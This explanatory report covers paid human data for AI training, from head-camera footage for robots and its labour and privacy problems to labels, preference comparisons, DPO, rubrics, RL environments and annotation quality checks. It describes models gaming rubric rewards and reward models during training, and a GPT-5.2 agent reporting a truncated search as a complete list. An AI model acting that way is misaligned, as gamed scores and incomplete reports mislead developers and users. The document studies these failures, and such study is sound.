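Pay can also change quickly. In May 2026 Instawork, an American staffing company, began recruiting market traders in Bengaluru to wear phones on headbands for five hours a day. *Bengaluru market vendors hired to train AI robots that could replace them* (Kava, 2026) reports that Instawork first offered 300 rupees an hour, then cut this to 200 for most of the traders within days. The traders had no written contract. Instawork said that contributors review the rate before accepting work. The company also advertised a fixed 25,000 rupees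 a month for people to repeat scripted tasks in rented Airbnb kitchens.

Some people film as part of their normal job. Shoba Kirubakaran, who packs aprons in a Karur textile factory for $90 a month, told NPR that the factory had given her a camera three times without explaining why. She learned from the reporter that the footage would train robots.

The largest collections differ in how they spread their hours across people and places. Egocentric-100K holds 100,405 hours from 14,228 workers, mostly in factories. Amirian and colleagues, who work for the data company Hub Labs, collected a tenth as many hours, but from 12,227 people in more than 15,000 homes and workplaces. Half of those people each recorded 21 minutes or less.

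There is evidence that this variety is worth paying for. Amirian and colleagues cite an experiment by Lin and colleagues in which people demonstrated tasks with hand-held grippers. A robot's score at pouring water rose from 0.14 after training in one environment to 0.74 after training in sixteen. Adding more objects to each of the sixteen environments made no difference.

Kava cites an estimate by Stellaris, an investment firm, that robotics laboratories will need 100 million to 1 billion hours of footage within two to three years. Awign, an Indian company with a network of 1.5 million gig workers, records just over 1,000 hours a day. At that rate it would need more than 250 years to reach the lower figure. *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) cites a model, Dyna-2, that has already been trained on a million hours of human video.

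### What human video adds to a robot's performance

Zheng and colleagues tested how the amount of human video affects performance. They trained versions of a model on 1,000 to 20,000 hours of video, then trained each version on the same remote-control demonstrations of five tasks, such as sorting cards and moving liquid with a syringe. Most tasks had 100 demonstrations. The average score, on a scale from 0 to 1 with credit for partly finished tasks, rose from 0.30 with 1,000 hours of video to 0.71 with 20,000. Each version had only two training runs, with roughly ten trials per task in each, so small differences could be due to chance, but a rise this large is unlikely to be.

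The model's error in predicting human hand movements fell by about the same amount each time the hours of training data doubled. Zheng and colleagues give the error as 0.024 − 0.003 ln(D), with D as the number of hours. D is probably in thousands of hours, because the formula otherwise gives an impossible negative error at 20,000 hours.

The best model also trained on a small matched set, with 50 hours of people and 4 hours of a robot doing similar tasks, recorded with the same kinds of camera. It improved the average success rate by 54 percent over a model without this earlier training. After one robot demonstration and 100 human ones, it folded a shirt with a success rate of 88 percent. Models that lacked either the large video collection or the small matched set failed this test, so human video reduced the need for remote control but did not eliminate it.

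Ma and colleagues tested whether human video can be better training data than the same number of hours of robot recordings. They trained a separate model on 5,000 hours of each, then trained both models on 1,500 remote-control demonstrations of 15 tasks. On other tasks, the model trained on human video had about 20 percent lower error when predicting a robot's recorded movements. On the 15 demonstrated tasks, the two models had similar errors.

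On a real robot, the model trained on human video succeeded in 92.5 percent of trials with familiar objects and 90 percent with new ones, against 40 percent and zero for the comparison model. The paper's abstract presents these gains as if the comparison model had trained on robot recordings, but it had trained on neither kind of recording before the final demonstrations. The trials therefore show only that training on human video works much better than training on neither. The only evidence that human video works better than robot recordings is a difference in prediction error.

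The human video in this experiment also came from HumanNet, so much of it was probably scraped rather than commissioned. The results support using human video, but they don't show that paying for it works better than finding it online.

Results also depend on the model's earlier training and the quality of the footage. *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) reports that adding human video nearly doubled performance in situations that appeared only in that video, provided the model had first trained on sufficiently varied robot data. Amirian and colleagues cite an experiment by Long and colleagues in which unfiltered Ego4D footage made a robot perform slightly worse. Footage with a steady camera and visible hands made it perform slightly better, but only a quarter of the hours met both conditions.

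### What a usable hour costs

If a developer has to discard most of what it buys, the price of a recorded hour says little about the real cost. A simple formula for one usable hour is:

cost = pay per recorded hour ÷ share of footage kept + hours of labelling × pay per hour of labelling

The following illustrative example uses the reported rates of filming pay in Los Angeles ($40) and Chennai (rounded to $2.50). The other figures in the first row are assumptions: the buyer pays for everything recorded and keeps half, and each hour kept takes four hours to label at $5 an hour. The other rows change one assumption at a time.

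| Illustrative case | Los Angeles | Chennai |
|---|---|---|
| Half kept, four hours of labelling | $100 | $25 |
| A quarter kept, as in Long and colleagues' experiment | $180 | $30 |
| 68 hours of labelling, as for Ego4D | $420 | $345 |
| Labelling by a model, ignoring computing costs | $80 | $5 |

Filming accounts for most of the first-row cost in Los Angeles, so the buyer saves most by rejecting less footage. In Chennai most of the cost is labelling, which gives companies there a strong reason to use models for that work. Hub Labs used a model to write the descriptions for all 72,754 of its video segments. The figures exclude cameras, recruitment and the vendor's profit.

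A buyer can also pass the cost of rejected footage to the people filming. In its job advertisement for a *wearable camera data contributor*, Claru offers to pay only for accepted hours and warns that people may need to record again. On those terms, the first Los Angeles figure would fall from $100 to $60, and someone with half their footage rejected would earn $20 for each hour recorded.

### Homes, bystanders and workplaces

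A head-mounted camera films whatever the wearer faces, including children, letters and computer screens, whereas a photographer can keep strangers out of the frame or ask them to sign a release. In Bengaluru, Kava watched a grocer's camera record customers as they paid. Deng and Zhou say such footage can also reveal employers' confidential working methods.

Ego4D's participants could review and cut their own video and withdraw at any time. The project generally required either that everyone in a controlled setting consent or that faces in public places be blurred. Hub Labs relies more on software. Its models check one frame every two to six seconds and cut footage showing children, other people's faces or readable private text, with a margin of five seconds. The company also removes sound, location and the contributor's identity before publication. A face that appears briefly between two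 checks can still get through. Anyone can download the collection, so Hub Labs can't recall every copy if a contributor changes their mind.

Filming in staged rooms avoids most bystanders. Objectways has fitted out one floor as a three-bedroom house, and Instawork uses its Airbnb kitchens. But staged rooms offer less variety, and the experiment by Lin and colleagues suggests that variety is what robots need most. Staged rooms also create risks for workers. Clifton Rosario, a trade union leader, asked Kava who would be responsible if someone were sexually harassed in a rented flat.

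Even when faces are removed from the footage, the wearer may not have agreed freely to film. Astha Kapoor of the Aapti Institute, which studies how technology affects people, told NPR that filming factory workers without explanation is "exploitation of labor". DW's *India's workers train AI that may replace them* (2026) reports that many factory workers fear surveillance and losing their jobs. Instawork did tell some traders that robots might one day do their work. Sushmitha, a tailor, told Kava that this "doesn't feel okay", but she was doing it for the pay. The company says contributors can withdraw and ask it to delete their recordings, but none of the workers Kava's outlet interviewed knew this.

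## How labels and feedback train a model

An operator who steers a robot supplies the exact movements the model should copy. Most other paid work gives less complete guidance, such as a choice between two answers. A training program has to convert this guidance into a number before using it to adjust the model's parameters.

### Labels and captions

An annotator who labels photographs for a recognition model sees a picture and chooses a category, such as "walrus". The model gives each category a probability. Its error on the picture, known as the loss, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave the annotator's choice:

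loss = −ln P(label, given the picture)

If the model gives the correct label, "walrus", a probability of 0.2, the loss is 1.61. Training raises that probability, and at 0.9 the loss is 0.11. When annotators outline objects instead, such as pedestrians, the program calculates a loss for each pixel based on whether the annotator placed it inside or outside the outline.

A model that describes pictures or answers questions about them needs detailed captions, not just category labels, because it learns by trying to predict each caption token by token from the picture. Image generators also need detailed captions.

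The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory, paid annotators to describe 712,000 web images for a collection called PixMo. Deitke, Clark and colleagues explain in *Molmo and PixMo* (2024) that people who type captions mention only a few obvious things, take a long time, and can paste in text from a commercial chatbot. Ai2 therefore asked annotators to talk about each picture for at least 60 seconds, later raised to 90, with seven questions to guide them. The recordings also served as proof that a person had done the work. Software transcribed the speech, and a language model tidied the transcripts into captions averaging 196 words, compared with 11 in COCO, an older and widely used collection.

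To measure the effect, Ai2 trained versions of one model with different numbers of captioned images. The average score on 11 tests was 74.9 with none, 75.5 with 89,000 and 76.9 with all 712,000. That two-point gain is modest for the amount of captioning involved, and most of it came from the first quarter of the images. The captions made more difference when annotators compared the models' replies directly. The version without captions won only 35 percent of the comparisons that didn't end in a tie. Captions that OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote for the same images worked about as well as the human ones.

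Ai2's annotators also described something in a picture and then clicked on every instance of it, which produced 2.3 million labelled examples. Ai2 used these to teach a model to count by pointing at each object before giving the total. This model counted correctly in 86.3 percent of test images, compared with 80.2 percent for one that had learned to give only the total. The clicks helped because they gave the model a method of counting as well as the right number. With the points in no particular order, accuracy fell to 74.1 percent.

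### Demonstrations

For a demonstration, the annotator sees a prompt, such as a request for a short story or a summary, and writes the answer a good assistant would give. The loss is the negative log-probability of the human answer. A language model produces text one token at a time, so this is a sum over the answer's tokens:

loss = −ln P(answer, given the prompt) = −Σ ln P(token, given the prompt and the earlier tokens)

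Suppose an answer has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25. The probability of the whole answer is their product, 0.1, so the loss is 2.30. The last token accounts for 1.39 of that because the model gave it the lowest probability. Training makes all three tokens more likely. Pre-training uses the same calculation on scraped text, but here the text is an answer that somebody wrote for the model to copy. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) still uses this loss in the first step of post-training.

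The best-known early use was InstructGPT, a set of GPT-3 models that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) report in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance site Upwork and the data vendor Scale AI, after a screening test. Their demonstrations covered about 13,000 prompts. Many prompts came from OpenAI's customers, but the contractors had to write the earliest ones because few people sent instructions to GPT-3 before it was trained to follow them.

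Demonstrations have two weaknesses as training data. The loss treats the annotator's answer as the only right one, so an equally good answer in different words counts as an error. Demonstrations also include only good answers, so the model gets no examples of what to avoid. Comparisons address both problems, and choosing the better of two answers is usually quicker than writing one.

### Preference comparisons and reward models

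OpenAI's contractors also ranked its models' answers. For each prompt, they put four to nine answers in order of quality. A ranking of nine answers gives 36 preference comparisons, one for each pair.

A reward model learns from these pairs. OpenAI made one by taking a language model that had already trained on demonstrations and replacing its last layer with one that outputs a single number, the reward. Nobody tells the model what the reward for any answer should be. It learns rewards that predict people's choices, using the Bradley-Terry formula, a statistical model of paired comparisons:

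P(A beats B) = σ(reward of A − reward of B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ turns any difference in reward into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give 0.5. If answer A has a reward of 1.2 and answer B has 0.2, the difference is 1.0 and the formula gives a 0.73 probability that the annotator chooses A. The loss is again the negative logarithm of the probability of the annotator's actual choice. If the annotator chose A, the loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31, and training moves the two rewards slightly further apart. If the annotator chose B, the loss is −ln 0.27, or 1.31, and training moves the rewards closer together by a much larger amount.

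Only the difference between two answers' rewards counts, so rewards of 11.2 and 10.2 give the same result as any other pair that differs by 1. The difference depends on how often people prefer one answer to the other, rather than on how much better it is. A small improvement that every annotator notices produces a larger difference than a big improvement that annotators disagree about.

OpenAI then used its reward model in reinforcement learning. The language model responded to 31,000 customer prompts for which no one had written or ranked answers, and the reward model scored the responses. This let the judgements of 40 people guide training on responses that none of them had read.

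A reward model is reliable only for answers similar to those it learned from. A language model that trains against it for long enough will find strange answers that score well but that people would dislike. OpenAI therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the model it had started with:

score = reward − β ln(P_new(answer) / P_old(answer))

P_old is the probability that the starting model gives the answer, P_new is the probability that the model in training gives it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.1 and the model in training is 20 times as likely as the starting model to give an answer, the penalty is 0.1 × ln 20, or 0.30. The answer must receive at least that much extra reward to justify the change.

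Contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When InstructGPT also had 175 billion parameters, contractors preferred its answers 85 percent of the time. On tasks such as summarising a text, InstructGPT invented information in 21 percent of its answers, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. Training on demonstrations alone improved the answers, and adding the comparisons improved them further.

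Most of the judges had also supplied the preferences used to train the model, which could have biased the results in its favour. OpenAI checked this with contractors who had produced none of the training data, and they preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. Ouyang and colleagues still describe the model as following the preferences of a particular group, mostly OpenAI's contractors and researchers. More than 96 percent of the data was in English. GPT-3 had learned to continue text, and 40 people's work was enough to make a much smaller model more useful to someone who wanted an answer, though this doesn't mean the smaller model knew more.

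### Direct preference optimization

Training a reward model and then running reinforcement learning against it is complicated and often unstable. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed how to train a model on the same human comparisons without either step.

Their method, known as DPO, starts from the score above, the reward minus the penalty for drifting. The model with the highest possible average score has an exact formula:

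P_new(answer) = P_old(answer) × e^(reward / β) / Z

Z is a number that makes the probabilities of all possible answers to a prompt add up to 1. Calculating it would mean adding up every possible answer, so nobody can use this formula directly. But it can be rearranged to give the reward:

reward = β ln(P_new(answer) / P_old(answer)) + β ln Z

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so Z is the same for both and cancels out. What remains contains only probabilities that the two language models can calculate:

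P(A beats B) = σ(β [ln(P_new(A) / P_old(A)) − ln(P_new(B) / P_old(B))])

The loss is again the negative logarithm of the probability of the annotator's choice, and the program reduces it by adjusting the language model itself. At the start, the new model is identical to the old one, so the formula gives 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. With β at 0.1, the bracket has to reach 10 before the formula gives 0.73. In answers of 100 tokens, the model can get there by making each token of A only about 5 percent more probable and each token of B about 5 percent less probable.

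Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO did at least as well as reinforcement learning at controlling the sentiment of text, summarising and holding a dialogue. They tested models of up to 6 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. In 2026, Banerjee and colleagues trained models to imitate the winning answer in each comparison, then used DPO to train them on both the winning and losing answers, so each human judgement was used in both steps.

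Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs as many human comparisons as training a reward model does, and it learns only from the pairs of answers in its dataset. A reward model can keep scoring new answers as the language model improves.

### Rubrics

A reward model gives scores without reasons, and it may learn to favour an irrelevant feature of the answers annotators tended to choose, such as length. An expert can instead write a rubric, which lists in advance what a good answer must contain. Another language model, the judge, checks an answer against each criterion, and a program combines the results into a reward.

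*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) describes how 182 legal and financial professionals wrote 1,100 questions and 19,356 criteria for grading the answers. PRBench is a test, but developers write training rubrics in much the same way. The professionals based each question on real work and wrote 10 to 30 criteria for its answer. Each criterion had to test one thing, be clearly true or false, and contain all the information needed to check it. The writer decided how important the criterion was, then gave it a weight from +10 for something essential to −10 for a severe error.

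In this illustration, a pharmacist writes the prompt "I take warfarin. Can I have ibuprofen for a headache?" Warfarin prevents blood clots, and taking ibuprofen with it makes dangerous bleeding more likely. The table lists the pharmacist's criteria and shows which ones each of three possible answers meets.

| Criterion | Weight | Correct but brief answer | Full answer with a dangerous error | Refusal to answer |
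|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advises against ibuprofen | +8 | Yes | Yes | No |
| States that ibuprofen with warfarin raises the risk of bleeding | +5 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Suggests paracetamol instead | +4 | No | Yes | No |
| Warns that regular paracetamol can strengthen warfarin's effect | +3 | No | Yes | No |
| Tells the patient to stop taking warfarin | −10 | No | Yes | No |
| **Score** | | **0.77** | **0.67** | **0.33** |

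The scores use a formula from *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), which treats every weight as positive. An answer earns the weight of each good thing it contains and each bad thing it avoids, and the program divides this total by the sum of all the weights. The brief answer earns 8 + 5 + 10 = 23 out of 30. The refusal earns 10 points just for not telling the patient to stop the medicine.

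A common form of reinforcement learning, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), then compares answers to the same prompt. The model writes a group of answers, and the program calculates an advantage for each:

advantage = (score − mean score of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. The dangerous answer scores above the table's mean of 0.59, so training would make it more likely. If the error had a weight of −40, that answer would score 0.33, the lowest of the three, and training would make it less likely. An expert who gets every criterion right can therefore still make dangerous answers more likely by setting the weights badly.

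A model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a group of answers that all get the same score. If it has a 10 percent chance of passing a task and makes eight attempts, all eight fail 43 percent of the time. Partial credit helps because failed attempts can still get different scores. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this at Vanguard, the American investment company, with a small model that rewrites search queries. Experts graded about 100 examples and explained their grades, and the team turned the explanations into four weighted criteria. Scores varied within 44 percent of groups, compared with 6.5 percent when the model could only pass or fail. The trained model found the right documents up to 6 percent more often. But the reward also included an automatic measure of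 the search results, and the training questions were general-knowledge questions from a public collection, so the improvement can't be credited to the experts' criteria alone.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared several kinds of feedback on 3,500 medical prompts. A model trained to imitate expert answers scored 20.4 percent on HealthBench, a medical test. One trained on a judge's overall ratings scored 23.9 percent, and one trained on physicians' rubrics scored 34.8 percent. HealthBench also uses physicians' rubrics, so the last model was trained on the same kind of grading as the test. Rubrics that a language model wrote from reference answers worked about as well as the physicians' rubrics.

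The gains from rubric training also appear to carry over to other tests. At the data vendor Surge AI, experts wrote 1,000 prompts with 10 to 40 criteria each, mostly for business writing and planning. In *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026) used them to train a model with 4 billion parameters. The share of criteria it met on new prompts rose by 15.5 percentage points, to within half a point of a model about 60 times its size that had not had this training. The smaller model also gained 8.4 and 10.1 points on two tests developed by other groups. Surge sells this kind of data, but the gains on those two tests can't be the result of scoring the model with Surge's own rubrics.

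### How a model games a rubric

If the pharmacist had written "mentions bleeding" instead of the second criterion in the table, the answer "bleeding is rare with ibuprofen, so go ahead" would earn the same 5 points as a correct warning. A model in training produces many answers to each prompt, and it will repeat any that earn points, including this one.

Combining two requirements in one criterion causes a different problem. If a criterion asks an answer to advise against ibuprofen and suggest paracetamol, a careless judge may give full credit to an answer that only suggests paracetamol. Mahmoud and colleagues examined 53,447 cases in which a judge gave credit that three stronger models all withheld. In about a third of them, the answer met only one part of a criterion that required two. In about a fifth, the answer was on the right topic but didn't make the required claim.

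With a weaker judge, such errors became more common as training went on. At first, the stronger models rejected 39 percent of the medical criteria that the trained model had newly earned credit for, and by the end they rejected 65 percent. With a better judge, the figure stayed between 15 and 21 percent.

Surge's rubric writers try to catch these faults before training. They grade an answer by hand and check that the judge gives the same verdict. Then they edit the answer so that the correct verdict changes, and check that the judge's verdict changes too. In the warfarin example, an answer edited from "raises the risk" to "lowers the risk" would still pass "mentions bleeding", which would reveal the fault in that criterion. One real criterion required a poem to "avoid alliteration", and the judge marked the words "his heart" as a violation. The writer had to specify poetic alliteration, the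 repetition of stressed consonants at the start of words. Rubric writers also restate what the user wants before writing any criteria. For example, one user summarised an economics article in fluent Spanish and asked for help improving their Spanish. A rubric based on the literal request would have rewarded lists of beginner's vocabulary.

Clear wording doesn't help with faults that the rubric leaves out. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the three stronger models to compare a model's answers from before and after medical training that used the better judge. They preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of prompts when given the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4 percent without it. The trained model's answers were more complete, but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90 percent of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and only 9 percent rewarded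 them for being correct or leaving something out.

No doctors judged the answers, and a language model wrote those rubrics, so experts might write better ones. But in HealthBench, which physicians wrote, 76 percent of the weight also rewards answers for what they include. Listing what an answer should contain is easier than listing all the ways it could go wrong.

### Reinforcement learning environments

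A reinforcement learning environment gives a model the practice it needs to learn to look up an order, notice that the record is incomplete and search again. A rubric for a written answer can't teach a model to do this.

*EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) describes a training environment that Surge built around a fictional online shop for computer parts. The model plays a customer support agent, with 23 tools for searching and changing more than 2,500 records, including customers, orders, warranties and company policies. The records have flaws found in real company data, such as conflicting times and missing details. Experts wrote the tasks and their rubrics, with criteria such as whether the response points out that a power supply is too weak for a graphics card.

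Some of the difficulties are easy for a person to spot. In one task, the model had to find all the November orders for a product, using a search tool that returns at most ten results. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 got exactly ten orders, none from before 18 November, and reported them as the full list. A person would probably have suspected there were more.

During training, the model attempted each task 16 times, each time in a separate copy of the shop so that a refund in one attempt couldn't affect the records in another. A judge scored each final response by the share of criteria it met, and GRPO made the higher-scoring attempts more likely. One pass through the experts' 1,000 training tasks therefore produced about 16,000 scored attempts without anyone demonstrating a solution.

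After training, the pass rate of GLM 4.6, a Chinese open-weight model, rose from 25.37 to 36.76 percent on 150 new tasks. To pass a task, a model must meet every criterion, which is much harder than scoring well on average. A model with an independent 95 percent chance of meeting each of 20 criteria would pass only 36 percent of tasks.

The model also improved by 4.5 to 7.4 percentage points on three outside tests of tool use, so what it learned was useful beyond the simulated shop. Mehta and colleagues credit the realistic workflows, varied tasks and expert rubrics. Training in a single environment can't show which of these mattered, or whether a cheaper simulation would have worked as well.

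### Human data in current models

Surge's business has followed the same path as this research. According to a profile by Contrary Research, the research arm of an investment firm, the company mainly sold labelled datasets until 2022 and then added demonstrations, comparisons and rubrics. By August 2026 it was marketing reinforcement learning environments as its biggest product. One vendor's marketing may not reflect what developers use most.

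The developers of the leading commercial models disclose less about their human data than Ai2, which publishes its datasets. In January 2026 Ai2 described Molmo2, a family of models that also understand video. *Molmo2* (Clark, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists nine new datasets, five annotated by people and four synthetic. Annotators again described aloud what they saw, this time in 104,000 videos. A language model combined their descriptions with machine-written details of individual frames, and the resulting captions average 924 words.

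People also did less writing than they had for InstructGPT. For 140,000 questions about videos, annotators wrote the questions, but Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 drafted the answers from machine-written captions. The annotators accepted each draft or asked for changes until it was right. For another dataset, a language model wrote more than 650,000 requests to find something in a video, and people found the right frame and clicked where the thing appeared.

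Those clicks taught Molmo2 to point at things in videos, which even large commercial models did poorly at the time. On a test of this skill, Molmo2 scored 38.4 out of 100, compared with 20.0 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The two models differ in many other ways, so the gap doesn't measure what the clicks contributed. Ai2 found that Molmo2 learned to point in videos more slowly than it learned other tasks, and gave the pointing data extra weight in training to compensate.

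## Checking the quality of human work

If an annotator labels a walrus as a seal, the model learns the mistake, so buyers check paid work before using it. Errors remain even in famous datasets. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2023) collects estimates of the share of wrong labels: 5.8 percent in ImageNet; 6.1 percent in the test part of CoNLL-2003, a collection of news text with the names marked; and 23.9 percent in TACRED, which records how the people and organisations in a text are related.

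### Why labels go wrong

Some errors begin with the instructions. If a guide to labelling street scenes doesn't specify whether a cyclist counts as a pedestrian, even careful annotators will label cyclists differently. Klie and colleagues recommend a pilot on a small batch with as many awkward cases as possible, because changing a rule later can force the buyer to redo earlier work. Only 22 percent of the roughly 300 papers they read on human-annotated text datasets mentioned a pilot.

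Annotators paid by the task also have a reason to hurry. At 5 cents a task, cutting the time spent on each from 30 seconds to 15 raises earnings from $6 an hour to $12. The Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* lists time pressure among the problems of American data workers, along with inadequate training and unclear measures of performance. Other annotators take their time but lack the knowledge the task requires.

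A few labellers don't try to rate accurately. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) quotes a contractor for several AI companies who felt guilty about the work and either rated outputs at random or deliberately chose the worst one.

### Tests, hidden questions and review

The cheapest control, admitting only people whose previous customers approved most of their work, is weak. Klie and colleagues cite an analysis by Kummerfeld that found no clear relation between approval rates and quality. For an online survey in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) recruited only people with approval rates above 98 percent, but still suspected most of their Mechanical Turk participants of using a chatbot.

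An entry test is more informative because applicants do a sample of the actual work. Surge AI uses such tests, according to Contrary Research. Someone has to write and mark the test, and a fair buyer pays applicants for their time. A test shows what people can do when they want the job, but not how carefully they will work a month later.

To check annotators' work, buyers mix in hidden questions whose answers they already know. An expert has to supply those answers, and buyers pay annotators for these items without getting new labels. If one item in 20 is a hidden question, labelling costs about 5 percent more.

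A small number of hidden questions gives only a rough measure of an annotator's accuracy. An annotator who is right 80 percent of the time has about a 20 percent chance of getting at least 18 out of 20 questions right, and one who is right 90 percent of the time has about a 13 percent chance of getting 16 or fewer right. A buyer who dismisses people based on 20 questions will therefore lose some good annotators and keep some poor ones. Hidden questions also tend to be clear-cut, since the expert has to be sure of the answer, so they reveal little about how annotators handle difficult cases.

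Experts can also inspect finished work, which catches mistakes that other controls miss. They cost more per hour than annotators, so buyers often have them inspect only a sample. If an expert checks 100 labels and finds five errors, the error rate for the whole batch could plausibly be from 2 to 11 percent. Klie and colleagues found that many published samples were too small to support firm conclusions.

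Inspecting items one at a time can also miss faults that appear only across the whole collection. In Sony AI's *The FHIBE Team* (2025), a researcher recalls that vendors supplied pictures of people with a range of skin tones, but only white people were shown swimming or doing yoga.

Some vendors monitor people as they work. Contractors for the data vendor Mercor have to install time-tracking software, according to Futurism. Extending the software to another worker costs little, but that worker has to accept surveillance. The software can show that a document was open for ten minutes, but not whether anyone read it, and it can't detect a contractor using a chatbot on their phone.

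Vendors publish little about how often they use these controls. Klie and colleagues found entry tests in 18 percent of the research papers, hidden questions in 9 percent and a separate checking step in 41 percent. They rated quality control as subpar in 30 percent. Some researchers may have run checks that they didn't report. One expert did the ratings, going over the papers several times because the budget didn't cover a second annotator.

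### Several annotators per item

A buyer can also ask several people the same question and keep the majority answer. Suppose three annotators each decide whether a photograph shows a walrus. Each is right 80 percent of the time, and their errors are independent, so one person's mistake doesn't make another's more likely.

- All three are right with probability 0.8³ = 0.512.
- Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384.

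The majority is therefore right 89.6 percent of the time. With five annotators, it is right 94.2 percent of the time.

Three annotators cost three times as much as one, but the buyer can save money by hiring the third only when the first two disagree. That happens with 32 percent of the photographs, so each photograph needs an average of 2.32 labels instead of three for the same accuracy. The buyer could also spend the money on more photographs. Three thousand labels can cover 3,000 photographs once, with about 600 errors, or 1,000 photographs three times, with about 104. For a test set, the smaller and cleaner collection is usually better, because wrong labels lower the scores of good models.

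These figures hold only if annotators make their errors independently. In practice, a blurred photograph or an ambiguous instruction can mislead all of them in the same way. In the table, each annotator is still right 80 percent of the time, but they all make the same mistake on some photographs and make independent errors on the rest.

| Photographs that mislead everyone | One annotator | Three annotators | Five annotators | Upper limit with more annotators |
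|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 89.6% | 94.2% | 100% |
| 10% | 80% | 86.9% | 89.0% | 90% |
| 20% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

In the bottom row, every error is shared, so extra annotators add cost without improving accuracy. Shared errors also make unanimous answers less trustworthy. When three independent annotators agree, they are wrong 1.5 percent of the time, but if 10 percent of the photographs mislead everyone, a unanimous answer is wrong 14 percent of the time.

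In *JABER*, Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026) describe how checkers can repeat an annotator's mistake in preference comparisons. An annotator picks the longer of two answers because it looks more thorough. A second person, asked to check the choice, approves it for the same reason, and so does a third. Yang and colleagues prove that a method treating these approvals as independent can become arbitrarily confident in the wrong answer.

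They propose estimating together whether the label is right and whether a shared bias is affecting the answers. When another check would be uninformative, the buyer can get a fresh label or send the item to an arbitrator. In simulations where shared bias made repeated checks unreliable, this method reduced the combined cost of checking and errors by an average of 4.65 percent compared with estimating the two separately. The saving is modest, and the method requires good estimates of how strongly each bias affects people's answers.

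### Estimating each annotator's reliability

Majority voting gives a careful expert and a person clicking at random one vote each. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate people's error rates without knowing any of the right answers. They developed the method for patient records, where the true answer is often unavailable. Applied to labels, it works as follows:

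1. Take the majority answer for each item as a provisional answer.
2. Compare each annotator's labels with the provisional answers, and estimate how often that person gives each label for each true category.
3. Use these estimates to recalculate the probability of each possible answer for every item, giving more weight to reliable annotators.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the results stop changing.

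For example, suppose the method estimates that Ana is right 95 percent of the time, and Ben and Carl 60 percent. Ana says a photograph shows a walrus, while the other two say it doesn't. If both answers were equally likely beforehand, the odds in favour of a walrus are:

(0.95 / 0.05) × (0.4 / 0.6) × (0.4 / 0.6) ≈ 8.4 to 1

The probability of a walrus is therefore 89 percent, although the majority voted against it. Someone who clicks at random on yes-or-no questions is right half the time, so their votes carry odds of 1 and don't affect the result. A saboteur who chooses the wrong answer 90 percent of the time is useful once the method has estimated this error rate, because it can then treat each of their votes as evidence for the opposite answer.

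The estimates also cover particular kinds of mistake. *Learning Supervised Topic Models for Classification and Regression from Crowds* (2018) applies a related method to photographs of places. Two annotators often labelled streets as "inside city", and the program learned to correct for this when they outvoted a third annotator. In one case it found the right label even though all three had chosen "inside city".

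The method doesn't reliably correct shared errors, because it also assumes that annotators err independently once the true answer is fixed. If most of them make the same mistake, the first provisional answers contain it, and the one person who was right looks unreliable. Small samples also cause errors. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* notes that the standard version often produces implausible error probabilities of exactly 0 or 1. An annotator who labels ten seals correctly may then seem never to mistake a seal for anything else, and a single vote from that person can overrule everyone else.

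Few researchers use statistical weighting to combine labels. Among the papers for which combining labels made sense, Klie and colleagues found that 1 percent used it and 34 percent used majority voting. Majority voting is much simpler, and they note that it often does nearly as well.

### Measuring agreement

About half the papers reported inter-annotator agreement. The simplest measure is the percentage of items on which two people give the same label, but they would agree on some items even if both were guessing. Cohen's kappa, the best-known correction, is:

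κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two annotators decide whether each of 100 photographs shows a person. They both say yes to 45 and both say no to 35. Only the first says yes to another ten, and only the second says yes to the last ten. Their observed agreement is 80 percent.

Each annotator said yes 55 times and no 45 times. If they had given these answers at random, both would have said yes to 0.55 × 0.55 = 30.25 percent of the photographs and no to 0.45 × 0.45 = 20.25 percent. Chance agreement is therefore 50.5 percent, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.505) / (1 − 0.505), or about 0.60.

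Whether that is good enough depends on the scale the buyer uses. It is "moderate" on one common scale and "fair to good" on another. Some researchers want at least 0.8. Klie and colleagues point out that these thresholds are arbitrary, and that many papers report a figure without interpreting it.

Kappa can also be low when annotators agree on almost everything. Suppose two annotators check 100 photographs for people. They both say no to 95 and yes to one, and they disagree on the other four, with each saying yes to two. They agree on 96 percent, but kappa is only 0.31, because two people who say no this often would agree on 94 percent by chance. The low kappa is still a useful warning, because they agreed on only one of the five photographs in which either of them saw a person.

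Fleiss's kappa measures agreement among more than two annotators, and Krippendorff's alpha also works when some labels are missing or when the labels are ratings on a scale. High agreement doesn't show that the labels are right, because annotators can make the same mistake.

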